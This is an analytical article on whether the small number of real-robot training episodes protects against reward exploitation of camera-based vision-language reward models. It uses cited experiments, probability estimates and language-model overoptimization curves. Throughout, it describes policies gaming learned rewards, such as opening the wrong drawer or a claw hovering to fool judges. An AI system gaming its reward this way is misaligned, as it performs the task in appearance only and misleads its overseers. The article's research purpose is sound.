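# Does the small number of real-robot training episodes limit reward exploitation?

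## How robots learn from camera-based rewards, and the claim about small samples

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot attempts a task and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the robot's control program to make highly rewarded behaviour more common. For physical robots, the reward has usually come from people, who either label attempts by hand or write and tune a formula for each task. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboReward* that this labour has greatly limited the use of reinforcement learning in robotics. Researchers increasingly use a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text together, to assign the reward instead. This saves labour, but it also means a robot can earn high rewards by producing images that the model misinterprets.

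*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a physics simulator in which a robot arm is instructed to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. A policy is the trained program that turns the robot's observations into actions, here camera images into arm movements. Many policies start out as a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large pretrained network that takes images and an instruction and outputs robot actions, but *CriticHack* uses a policy specific to the task. One attempt, from start to reset, is called an episode or rollout.

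An episode succeeds in this task if the robot opens the middle drawer by at least 54 millimetres. The simulator records the position of every drawer, so Luo and colleagues could directly measure true success, meaning whether the robot did the task, independently of whatever scored it during training. On a physical cabinet, a person has to check the drawer or it needs a sensor.

The reward model is a learned model that scores an episode or a frame, here from images and the instruction, without access to the drawer's position. Robometer, one of the reward models Luo and colleagues used, takes eight frames from the episode and outputs a probability that the robot has succeeded by the last frame. Lee and colleagues' model takes the video of a whole episode and outputs a progress grade from 1 to 5.

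Such models sometimes score a failed episode or frame as a success, which is called a false positive. In *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of roughly 150 systems for judging robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues cite a case from Lee and colleagues in which a general-purpose model passed a failed attempt to open a drawer. *VLAW* (2026) reports too many false positives when its reward model was asked for a plain yes or no, so it counted an episode as a success only if the model's probability for "yes" exceeded 0.8. The phrasing of the instruction can also affect the score. In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), Jeung, Yoon and colleagues give the example of a reward model that scored the same robot video under two instructions with the same meaning. One told the robot to pick a radish and then put it in a pink bowl, and the other began with "After picking radish".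 The two scores were at opposite ends of the five-point scale.

An obvious candidate for a false positive at the cabinet is an episode where the arm opens the upper drawer. This is a wrong-object failure, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object the instruction did not name.

### The training loop

In each round of training, the robot runs the current policy for one or more episodes while the cameras record. The reward model then scores the images against the instruction. Lee and colleagues' model gives one score at the end of the episode. The model in *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates progress at each time step on a scale from −100 to 100, and the training code clips and rescales the estimate into a reward.

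Next the algorithm updates the policy. Its target is the expected return,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where π is the policy, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. Roughly speaking, the update makes the actions in high-scoring episodes more likely and the actions in low-scoring episodes less likely. Then the scene goes back to its starting state and the loop begins again.

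A training run's sample budget is the number of episodes it collects. Luo and colleagues collected 126 episodes per round for 40 rounds, a budget of 5,040. They did this in a physics simulator, where a reset takes one software command. On a physical robot, somebody or something has to close the drawer again, check that the arm has not jammed, and stop it if it is about to break the cabinet. *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026) lists failures, resets and safety as the limits on a robot's practice when no operator is present.

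The update does not use any measure of true success, so if opening the upper drawer scores well, the policy will learn to open it more often. But training can reinforce only what the robot has done, or something similar enough for the network to generalize to it. Even a camera view that would completely fool the reward model has no effect on a run in which the robot never produces that view. An outcome's base rate, which is how often the policy produces it before reinforcement learning starts, therefore matters a great deal. When the base rate is near zero, the robot has to produce the outcome by chance before training can reinforce it.

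### What counts as reward exploitation

Reward exploitation, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, means gaining reward-model score through behaviour that does not do the task. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied the first formal definition of when a reward permits this. It compares the order in which two rewards rank policies. Write J₁ for the expected return under the learned reward and J₂ for the expected return under the true one. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

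J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite ways.

Suppose the task is to open the middle drawer, but the reward model gives 1 to any episode in which a drawer opens and 0 to the rest. Policy A opens the middle drawer in six episodes out of ten and opens nothing in the other four. Policy B opens the middle drawer in four, the upper drawer in another four, and nothing in two. Policy A averages 0.6 and policy B averages 0.8, so training on this reward favours B even though A does the task more often.

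Reward hacking can occur even when the true success rate rises during training. A policy that starts with two successes out of ten and ends up as policy B has doubled its success rate, but it has also learned to open the wrong drawer. Some definitions would not count this as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) sets out one that Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024: a learned reward that correlates with the true reward is hackable if the best policy under the learned reward does worse on the true reward than a reference policy. By this standard, there is no hacking if the reference is the policy before training and B is the best policy the learned reward can produce. The ordering definition still counts this case as hacking, because policy A was available and scored lower on the learned reward.

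A reward can omit part of a task without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. But a reward that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, which is worth twice as much to the owner.

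Whether a reward is hackable depends on the set of policies considered. Skalse and colleagues proved that over the set of all policies, including those that pick actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is the same for all policies. Almost any learned reward is therefore hackable in theory. Over any finite set of policies, however, some useful and unhackable substitute for the true reward always exists. Whether a particular training run exploits its reward depends on which policies the run reaches, and Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

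Several other failures resemble reward exploitation. For example, a robot may learn nothing because its scores are too flat or too noisy. Schroeder and colleagues distinguish this from exploitation by comparing perceived success, as scored by the reward model, with true success. They call a failure "reward hacking" when perceived success is high but true success is low, and "signal-limited" when both are low. The difference matters for short runs because a policy that has learned very little will also show very little exploitation.

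Simulated agents can exploit flaws in a physics engine even when the reward is sound. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes seekers in a simulated game of hide-and-seek that learned to surf across the floor on top of boxes, because the physics engine let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The seekers did find the hiders, so the score was right and the flaw was in the physics. In another of the paper's examples, the scores themselves were wrong, because a robot claw learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the people judging it believed it had grasped the object. Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between these two kinds of case is fuzzy, but a physical robot has no physics engine to exploit, so any comparison of simulation with hardware must exclude cases like box surfing.

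A policy can also train inside a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what the robot will see after an action. If the policy gains return from the world model's prediction errors, the failure is called model exploitation. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that computes its reward, as a separate problem.

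### The argument in five premises

Exploitation often gets worse as training goes on. Skalse and colleagues describe how the learned and true rewards rise together at first, then the true reward collapses while the learned one keeps rising. This second stage is called overoptimization. A run is driven towards it by optimization pressure, which is how hard training pushes the policy towards high reward. Researchers usually measure this pressure by how far the policy's behaviour has moved from where it began.

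Most of the cases of reward exploitation that Dharna and colleagues collect come from games and simulators. The problem looks milder on physical robots, possibly because they do not practise for long enough to learn to exploit their rewards.

1. Hardware runs collect far fewer episodes than simulation runs.
2. The behaviour that fools a reward model lies in rare states, which take many episodes to find.
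3. Hardware runs therefore stop before overoptimization sets in.
4. This shortage of episodes, and not something else about hardware, explains why exploitation looks milder there.
5. The protection weakens as robot fleets and world models multiply the available experience.

No published paper appears to state all five premises together or test them as one argument, though most of the premises have been stated separately. The underlying question is how far a policy can train against a learned judge before the score stops reflecting how well the robot does the task. Wan and colleagues call this question "largely undeveloped" in robotics in their survey of reward models and other ways of judging robots.

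Hardware runs are small, which is the least controversial part of the claim. Wan and colleagues note that real-robot episodes take physical time, which limits large-scale sampling.

An earlier form of the claim about rare states appears in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. An agent has to produce misleading observations through its own actions, whereas a researcher trying to fool an image classifier can edit the pixels directly. A robot would have to physically arrange the scene so that the camera sees the wrong thing. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) gives an example from simulated control, where a faulty sensor adds a bonus to the reward only while the robot's speed and the contact forces on it both exceed set thresholds. Random movement is unlikely to meet both conditions at once. Skalse and colleagues suggested weighting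 hackability by the probability that training will encounter the relevant policies.

However, once a partly misleading behaviour earns a slightly better score, the training update makes it more frequent, which gives the robot more chances to find a worse one. Wan and colleagues accept that the wrongly scored region may be rare but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that a policy in training is in effect searching for such regions, so one is enough to make the score unusable. The disagreement is about how quickly that search succeeds, which must depend on how often the robot makes a rewarded mistake before training has reinforced one.

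Earlier theoretical work also supports the idea that stopping early protects a run. Skalse and colleagues concluded that in practice people must prevent reward hacking by limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimization. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) develops the second option into a training procedure with a mathematical stopping rule, which gives up some reward that further training would have gained. A hardware run stops for practical reasons, such as a worn gripper or the end of the time booked on the robot. It may well stop before further training would start to make the robot worse at the intended task, but this isn't guaranteed.

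The closest thing to a direct statement of this premise comes from outside robotics. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces and extends an earlier study of how to prevent reward hacking. Its pilot runs used at most about 3,000 training steps, compared with about a million in the earlier study. It includes the caveat that the absence of hacking may partly reflect too little optimization, since "an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack". That is a good reason to distrust a short run that shows no hacking. It is a weaker explanation when a robot has clearly learned its task with little training, because its policy has already moved some distance towards high reward.

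Nobody seems to have defended the claim that the small number of episodes alone makes reward exploitation look mild on real robots, and other explanations are possible. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) describes how a policy can reach states unlike any in a success classifier's training data, which the classifier then mistakenly labels as successes. According to the paper, the severity of this problem depends strongly on which examples of failure the classifier was trained on. Two real-robot runs of equal length could therefore show very different amounts of exploitation.

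*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes an early claim related to the forecast, that a workable hack is more likely to exist when the agent and its available strategies are more complex. The claim does not cover the number of episodes. On this view, more experience would matter mainly because it lets a robot try more of its available strategies.

The premises can fail separately. If the initial policy already opens the wrong drawer fairly often, and the reward model gives that a high score, the robot doesn't need to discover a rare behavior, so a small budget offers little protection. The forecast would also be much weaker, because exploitation would already be possible in today's hardware runs. Alternatively, exploits could be rare and hardware runs short, as the argument says, but exploitation could appear milder because the reward models are better trained or people are watching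 the robot. In that case, adding episodes might change little while those safeguards stayed in place. To distinguish these possibilities, experiments would need to vary the number of episodes while holding the task, the initial policy and the reward model fixed.

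## How many episodes robots collect, and what that number can find

Robotics papers measure training runs in hours, episodes or control steps (single commands to the robot), and many don't give all three. Hours often include time spent resetting the scene, and an episode can contain anywhere from two seconds to two minutes of movement. Many policies also choose several control steps at once (an "action chunk"), so a policy may make only a tenth as many decisions as the robot receives commands.

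### Sample budgets on hardware and in simulation

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from the one behind *CriticHack*, describes training robot arms with a system called HIL-SERL. The tasks included pushing a memory card into a motherboard and whipping one block out of a Jenga tower. Training took 6 hours for threading a timing belt over two pulleys, and between 1 and 2.5 hours for every other task. Every trained policy succeeded in all of its evaluation trials.

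Luo and colleagues list control steps and maximum episode lengths for HIL-SERL, but not episode counts. Training on memory card insertion took 32,000 steps with at most 100 steps per episode, so the robot completed at least 320 episodes. The final policy needed 4.8 seconds per insertion, or 48 steps at ten commands a second. If every training episode had been that fast, there would have been about 670, so the true number is probably between 320 and 670. Every Jenga episode ran for the full 20 steps, so the 10,000 training steps made exactly 500 episodes.

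*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a large VLA frozen and trains a small network to adjust its actions during the most delicate seconds of a task, such as plugging in an Ethernet cable or driving a tiny screw. Each run took 400 to 1,000 episodes and produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data, not counting resets. *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), a summary by Physical Intelligence, the company that developed the method, reports that the Ethernet run took two hours in total, including only 15 minutes of robot practice.

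In both of these papers the reward came mostly from people or from a classifier for a single task. Runs with general-purpose reward models have been shorter still. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a model called VLAC, which compares two camera images and estimates how far the task has moved forwards or backwards between them. Success on four tasks rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 episodes. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the reward model of the same name, trained a robot for 10,000 control steps in about 40 minutes. Episodes could last at most 240 steps, so the run contained at least 42 episodes.

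Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, present AutoSERL, which also needs very little human help. It uses a single recorded demonstration to steer the robot back whenever it strays or gets stuck, and a person marks each episode as a success or a failure. Training took between 8 and 45 minutes on six tasks. The paper gives no episode counts, but one drawer-opening test ran past 19,500 steps. With a limit of 300 steps per episode, that is at least 65 episodes.

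Training runs on real robots can be much larger. In 2018 Dmitry Kalashnikov and colleagues at Google published QT-Opt, a grasping system that learned from more than 580,000 attempts by seven robot arms. Collecting those attempts took about 800 robot-hours, far more than most laboratories would spend on one skill.

Simulation runs vary at least as much. The *CriticHack* runs of Luo and colleagues used 5,040 episodes. In 2021, Nikita Rudin and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk by simulating 4,096 copies at once on one graphics processor. Each copy contributed 24 control steps to each of 1,500 updates, for a total of about 147 million steps in under 20 minutes.

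Figures in the table are as reported unless marked "computed". Each computed episode count is the number of steps divided by the maximum episode length, so the true count is higher if any episodes ended early. The walking robot's count is based on an assumed episode length of 1,000 steps.

| Run | Time | Episodes | Control steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues, Robometer on hardware | about 40 minutes | at least 42 (computed) | 10,000 |
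| Liu and colleagues, AutoSERL, six tasks | 8 to 45 minutes | at least 65 in one drawer test (computed) | 19,500 in the same test |
| Zhai and colleagues, VLAC, four tasks | – | up to 200 | – |
| Luo and colleagues, HIL-SERL, eleven tasks | 1 to 2.5 hours | at least 120 to 500, depending on the task (computed) | 10,000 to 50,000 |
| Luo and colleagues, HIL-SERL, timing belt | 6 hours | at least 540 (computed) | 108,000 |
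| Xu and colleagues, RL tokens, four tasks | 15 minutes to 5 hours, without resets | 400 to 1,000 | 45,000 to 900,000 (computed from 50 commands a second) |
| QT-Opt, seven arms, 2018 | about 800 robot-hours | more than 580,000 | – |
| Luo and colleagues, *CriticHack*, simulated drawer | – | 5,040 | 1.5 million (computed) |
| Rudin and colleagues, simulated walking, 2021 | under 20 minutes | about 147,000 (computed) | 147 million (computed) |

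Premise 1 therefore holds for the typical run at a single laboratory, but the size of the gap depends on the comparison. The largest RL-token run had a fifth as many episodes as the simulated drawer run. The gap in decisions is similar. At ten commands per chunk, five hours of robot data contain about 90,000 decisions, compared with 378,000 in the drawer run.

The walking run is more than a hundred times larger than any of the recent hardware runs, but its reward was a hand-written formula calculated from the simulator's own measurements, and the robot used no camera. A run with camera-based rewards also has to render images and pass them through a large vision model, so the walking run is a poor guide to how many episodes such a run would normally collect. For camera-based rewards, 5,040 episodes is the more relevant comparison.

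### The chance of finding an exploit

Premise 2 says that the behaviour that fools a reward model lies in rare states. Elementary probability gives a rough idea of how rare it has to be for a short run to miss it. Suppose the policy stumbles on a particular exploit in a fraction p of episodes, and that each episode is an independent draw. The chance of missing it every time in N episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of finding it at least once is

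P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When p is small, the chance of finding the exploit is very close to 1 − e^(−Np), so only the product of N and p matters. A run needs about 3/p episodes to have a 95% chance of finding it, which comes from solving (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05.

If an exploit occurs on average once in 10,000 episodes, it has about a 5% chance of appearing in a hardware run of 500 episodes. The chance is about 39% in a simulation run of 5,000 episodes and reaches 95% at about 30,000. In a run of 100,000, the exploit is almost certain to appear.

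| Chance per episode | 50 episodes | 500 episodes | 5,000 episodes | 100,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 39.5% | 99.3% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 39.4% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.3% | over 99.9% |

This is the strongest argument for small budgets, but it holds only for exploits within a certain range of frequencies. Any exploit that occurs more often than about once in 170 episodes will probably turn up in a run of 500, and a run of 5,040 extends that to about once in 1,700. The difference between the two budgets matters mainly for exploits between those rates, since more common ones will probably turn up in both runs and both could easily miss much rarer ones.

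A short run with no false positives is only weak evidence that they are rare. Liang and colleagues recorded none in their first hardware task when Robometer supplied the reward. If the run had 42 episodes, then by the same formula that result would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 7% per episode, at the 95% confidence level. More episodes without a false positive would lower this limit.

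They also ran the same task with RoboReward, the reward model that Lee and colleagues developed, and the exploit was common. The robot had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. RoboReward often gave its top score when the robot handled some other object, and a top score ended the episode. The run produced 45 false positives and 6 true positives. True success still rose from 20% to 55%, compared with 85% under Robometer. With false positives this frequent, a robot would probably encounter one within its first few attempts, so cutting training from thousands of episodes to fifty would offer almost no protection. Premise 2 was therefore false for that combination of policy, task and reward model.

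However, there is good evidence that short hardware runs can miss rare states. The evidence concerns the intended behaviour, which may itself be rare at the start of training. Luo and colleagues trained policies on three of the HIL-SERL tasks without demonstrations or human corrections, and none ever succeeded. Even with 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48% on the memory card task and zero on a car dashboard task that needed two arms. Liu and colleagues compared AutoSERL with SERL, an earlier system that also learns from demonstrations but lacks the automatic steering. Given 20 demonstrations and the same training time as AutoSERL, SERL failed all 50 evaluation trials on four of the six tasks.

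If a robot can't learn to insert a plug without help in the time available, it is also unlikely to learn an exploit that needs equally precise movements. But many mistakes need much less precision. Picking up the wrong object is no harder than picking up the right one, and moving an object roughly where it should go is easier than inserting it. Premise 2 is plausible for elaborate tricks, such as arranging objects to create a misleading view, but much less plausible for ordinary mistakes that resemble the task.

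The formula also covers only one exploit at a time, while a large reward model may have many unrelated flaws. If it has a hundred, and the robot triggers each one once in 10,000 episodes, about 1% of episodes will trigger at least one. A run of 500 episodes then has a 99% chance of finding at least one. Premise 2 therefore depends on the policy's total rate of false positives, which can be much higher than the rate of any particular one.

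### Why the chance changes during training

Episodes in a training run are not independent draws from a fixed policy, because the policy changes after each update. If pᵢ is the chance of finding the exploit in episode i, given that no earlier episode found it, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N) ≈ 1 − e^(−(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)).

The approximation holds when each chance is small. It replaces Np with the sum of the chances over the whole run, and that sum can be very different from an estimate based on the initial policy.

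Suppose the chance of finding the exploit in a single episode starts at 1 in 10,000 and doubles every 50 episodes. By the end of a 500-episode run, the chance per episode is about 5%, and the chance that the run has found the exploit at least once is about 99%. If the chance per episode had stayed at 1 in 10,000, the run would have had about a 5% chance of finding it. If the chance per episode halves every 50 episodes instead, the run has about a 1% chance of finding the exploit, however long it continues. These rates are invented, but they show that whether training moves the policy toward or away from the exploit can matter more than the number of episodes.

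A dense reward, which scores progress throughout the episode, can raise the chance of finding an exploit. Suppose an exploit requires two unusual moves, each of which the robot makes by accident once in 100 episodes. If the moves are independent and only the combination scores well, the robot will find it once in 10,000 episodes. But if the first move alone earns a slightly higher score, about 300 episodes give the robot a 95% chance of finding that move. Once training has made the move common enough to appear in half of all episodes, the combination occurs once in 200, and the robot will probably find it within another 600 episodes. The search then takes somewhat over 900 episodes, including the time to learn the first move, instead of 30,000.

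There is some evidence that dense rewards speed up learning, though it covers only intended behaviour. Liang and colleagues trained simulated robots to close a drawer and a microwave door, using Robometer's progress scores in some runs and a reward only for success in others. The progress scores made learning two to four times as sample-efficient. Nothing in the training algorithm restricts that benefit to correct behaviour, so if the scores also rise on the way to a false positive, they should make it easier to find too.

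Robots trained on hardware can discover behaviour that nobody showed them. In the Ethernet task, the robot of Xu and colleagues learned to press the connector against the port and wiggle it when the first attempt failed, a movement that appeared in none of the demonstrations. Half of the final policy's insertions were also faster than every human demonstration. This took only about 15 minutes of robot data, with a reward that recorded only success or failure at the end of each episode. Wiggling is a useful skill and only a small step from what the robot already did, but it still shows that a few hundred episodes can be enough to discover something new.

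Some systems check for success throughout the episode and stop as soon as they detect it, so each episode also gives the reward model many chances to make a mistake. If the chance of a false positive were 1 in 10,000 for each image, and errors were independent, about 1% of 100-image episodes would contain one. In practice, neighbouring images look almost the same, so a model that classifies one correctly will usually classify the next one correctly too. The true figure would be lower than 1%, perhaps much lower. The effect largely disappears when the reward model gives one score for the whole episode.

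Safety and cost, however, give researchers reason to keep the robot close to behaviour that already works, which can make it less likely to reach unusual states than if it explored freely.

AutoSERL is an extreme case. During early training, it normally intervenes when the robot's hand is more than 2 centimetres from the relevant part of the demonstration. Liu and colleagues found that reducing this distance to half a centimetre made interventions too frequent and left the robot too little room to explore. They also list a narrow range of movement for each task. In the drawer task, the hand can move 2 centimetres along one horizontal axis and 4.5 along the other. With so little room, the robot would be unlikely to reach a neighbouring drawer, so it might never make that mistake, however many episodes it ran. AutoSERL stops intervening once the policy can succeed with few interventions, but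 the limits on movement would remain.

HIL-SERL narrows the search more gradually. Luo and colleagues mapped where the robot's hand went while the robot learned to insert the memory card. As training went on, the hand's positions formed a funnel around the demonstrations and corrections, leading from the starting area to the slot. Late episodes therefore explored much less new territory than early ones, so the robot searched less widely than the total number of episodes suggests.

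Pretrained policies have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues train their small network, the actor, to minimize

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²,

where x is the current state, a is the actor's action chunk and ã is the chunk that the VLA proposed. Q is an estimate of future reward, and β sets the penalty for departing from the proposal. An exploit that requires very different movements has to promise a large gain in reward to overcome the penalty. When Xu and colleagues set β to zero, performance dropped more than it did when they removed any other part of the method, because the actor then had to explore the full range of possible actions.

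But a policy that stays close to its starting point also keeps the mistakes it started with. The robot in the bowl experiment used a frozen VLA too, and training could only steer it among movements the VLA could generate, which included picking up the wrong objects. Restricting a policy this way makes new exploits harder to find, but an exploit that the initial policy already performs can remain just as common.

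### Finding an exploit and learning to repeat it

After a single lucky episode, a policy learns to exploit its reward only if the training algorithm identifies which actions led to the high score and makes them more likely. Whether this happens depends partly on how long the algorithm keeps the data.

PPO, the algorithm in the main *CriticHack* experiments, trains on each round's episodes ten times and then replaces them with a fresh set, so a single example influences one round of updates. If an exploit turns up once in 10,000 episodes, a run of 5,040 has about a 40% chance of including it at least once but only a 9% chance of including it at least twice. Unless the updates from the first example make the exploit much more common, the policy will probably drift away from it before it happens again. So 3/p can greatly underestimate how many episodes such an algorithm needs to learn a rare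 exploit.

Most of the hardware systems above store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. This lets them learn from little data, but it also lets them learn more from a single accidental reward. Suppose each update draws 128 stored steps at random, and the algorithm makes one update for every step the robot takes. If the robot reaches a rewarded step by chance halfway through the run, the algorithm will have drawn that step about 128 × ln 2, or 89, times by the end. Xu and colleagues make five updates per step, which would multiply the figure by five at the same batch size. They also store overlapping action chunks, starting a new one every two control steps, so the same few seconds of movement supply several training examples.

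Replay therefore weakens the protection offered by a small number of episodes, because an exploit no longer has to happen often to influence training. Some protection remains because the robot still has to find the exploit once. Replaying an exploit also doesn't make it more reliable. If the false positive depended on a brief reflection or an unusual camera image, the robot's later attempts to repeat it would mostly score badly. Those failures would also enter the replay buffer and lower the estimated value of the behaviour.

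A policy may learn little even from frequent rewards if the algorithm can't trace them back to the right actions. Xu and colleagues tested two other methods on the Ethernet task that choose actions one control step at a time. One of them, PLD, started from a VLA that could already insert the cable fairly reliably, so finding a successful episode should have been easy. Both methods still failed to learn the task effectively with the same amount of data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the hundreds of steps between the early actions and the reward at the end. These methods would presumably have found it just as hard to learn an exploit whose reward came that long after its early actions.

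When the algorithm suits the task, though, reinforcement can be very fast. In the bowl experiment, Robometer identified only 18 successes, which helped raise the success rate from 20% to 85%. The algorithm also learned from progress scores at every step, so the 18 successes don't account for all the improvement. But the run shows that a policy can change a great deal within 40 minutes. If a false positive is common to begin with, the algorithm has plenty of time to reinforce it in a hardware run of ordinary length.

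### How much a reward can teach

Another argument that short runs are safe is that they provide little information about the reward. If the reward is a single yes or no at the end of each episode, an episode can convey at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. A run of 500 episodes yields at most 500 bits, about as much as 63 characters of plain text. It seems unlikely that a robot could learn an elaborate way to fool a camera from so little feedback.

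The usual amount is even smaller, because the answer is often predictable. If the reward is positive with probability p, the average information per episode is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A success-or-failure reward provides an average of one bit of information per episode when the two outcomes are equally likely. When only one episode in 10,000 earns a reward, the average falls to about 0.0015 bits. Almost every episode then returns zero, so the algorithm learns almost nothing about where the reward might be.

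However, a policy needs little information to learn an exploit it can already perform. Singling out something that happens once in 10,000 episodes takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, a tiny part of the 500-bit maximum. But a reward this rare supplies only 0.0015 bits per episode, so accumulating 13.3 bits takes about 9,000 episodes. That is close to the 10,000 episodes a robot would need, on average, to find the exploit by chance. For rare exploits and yes-or-no rewards, the information argument is therefore largely the same as the search argument and adds little independent support to premise 2.

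The small number of episodes offers hardly any protection against common exploits. Singling out an exploit that happens in one episode out of eight takes only three bits of information. Real algorithms use information far less efficiently than this calculation assumes, but even a short run provides many more bits than the three needed.

The limit of one bit also doesn't apply to many of the reward models that robots now use. RoboReward's five-point scale can convey up to 2.3 bits per score. Robometer and VLAC can score progress throughout an episode, so a run with a few dozen episodes may contain thousands of scores. An image usually looks much like the one before it, so these scores overlap heavily and don't each add a separate piece of information. Even so, they can show the algorithm which part of an episode went well, something a single final score can't do directly.

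Value learning also gets around the limit. Most of the hardware methods here train a critic, a network that estimates how much reward will follow from a state and action. After a successful episode, training first raises the critic's estimates for the last few steps, and later updates raise the estimates for earlier steps. If a failed episode went through some of the same states, the critic can assign a high value to that part of it, even though the episode earned nothing. The reward is still the only evidence of which outcomes are good, but the algorithm combines it with a large amount of data on how the robot's actions change the scene.

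Exploitation can also occur without dense rewards. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues gave the policy just one Robometer score at the end of each episode, and training still made wrong-object failures more common. The initial policy already made that mistake in 14.1% of episodes, so training did not have to discover it. In a more restricted version of the drawer experiment, they froze the policy and trained only a selector. The selector chose one of 24 fixed patterns of random noise, a choice that takes at most 4.6 bits, and the policy turned that pattern into movements. With one of the two training algorithms they tried, wrong-object failures came to dominate and true success fell in both runs.

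## Overoptimization curves from language models, and what they say about robots

Premise 3 is that hardware runs stop before overoptimization begins. Testing this directly would require training a robot well past that point and measuring its true success throughout. Researchers have mostly run such experiments on language models, because a language model can produce thousands of responses in the time a robot needs for a few episodes. In these experiments, the policy is the language model, an episode is one response to a prompt, and the reward model scores text instead of images.

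### Measuring how far a policy has moved

The usual measure of optimization pressure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares how likely two policies are to produce each outcome. If the initial policy π₀ produces outcome x with probability π₀(x), and the trained policy π produces it with probability π(x), then

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) log[π(x)/π₀(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a KL of zero, and there is no upper limit.

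Suppose a robot opens the wrong drawer in 10% of episodes before training and in 50% afterwards, and its behaviour is otherwise the same. The KL is 0.5 log(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.5 nats. Opening the wrong drawer in every episode would take log 10, or 2.3 nats. In general, making an outcome with base rate p certain takes at least log(1/p) nats.

### The original curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first detailed measurements of how the quality of a language model's output changes as the model is trained against a learned reward. They needed far more quality judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. Its score, called the gold reward, stands in for true quality, and the language model is never trained against it.

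Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold reward as better. They trained much smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each small model and tracked the gold reward.

They did this in two ways. The first was best-of-n, which draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the small reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, the algorithm used in the main *CriticHack* experiments.

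One of their examples is a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a learned reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a remark about tornadoes, which raised the learned reward to 0.90 but lowered the gold reward to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, the winner was a definition of a pothole and the gold reward was back up to 0.55. Single prompts are this erratic, but the averages over many prompts followed smooth curves:

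best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)

Here R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), with a gain of a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b log d − b, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), with a gain of b exp(a/b − 1).

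Gao and colleagues plot their fitted constants but don't print the values, so the numbers here are only illustrative. With a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, and the gain is back to zero at 25 nats. With a = 1, reinforcement learning peaks at about 7.4 nats if b is 0.5, about 20 if b is 0.4, and about 106 if b is 0.3. The position of this peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest error in b makes a predicted stopping point useless. Constants fitted to a language model therefore can't be used to decide when to stop training a robot.

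Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they warn that it probably fails for policies that have barely changed from their starting point. This limitation matters here because, under premise 3, hardware runs fall early on the curve.

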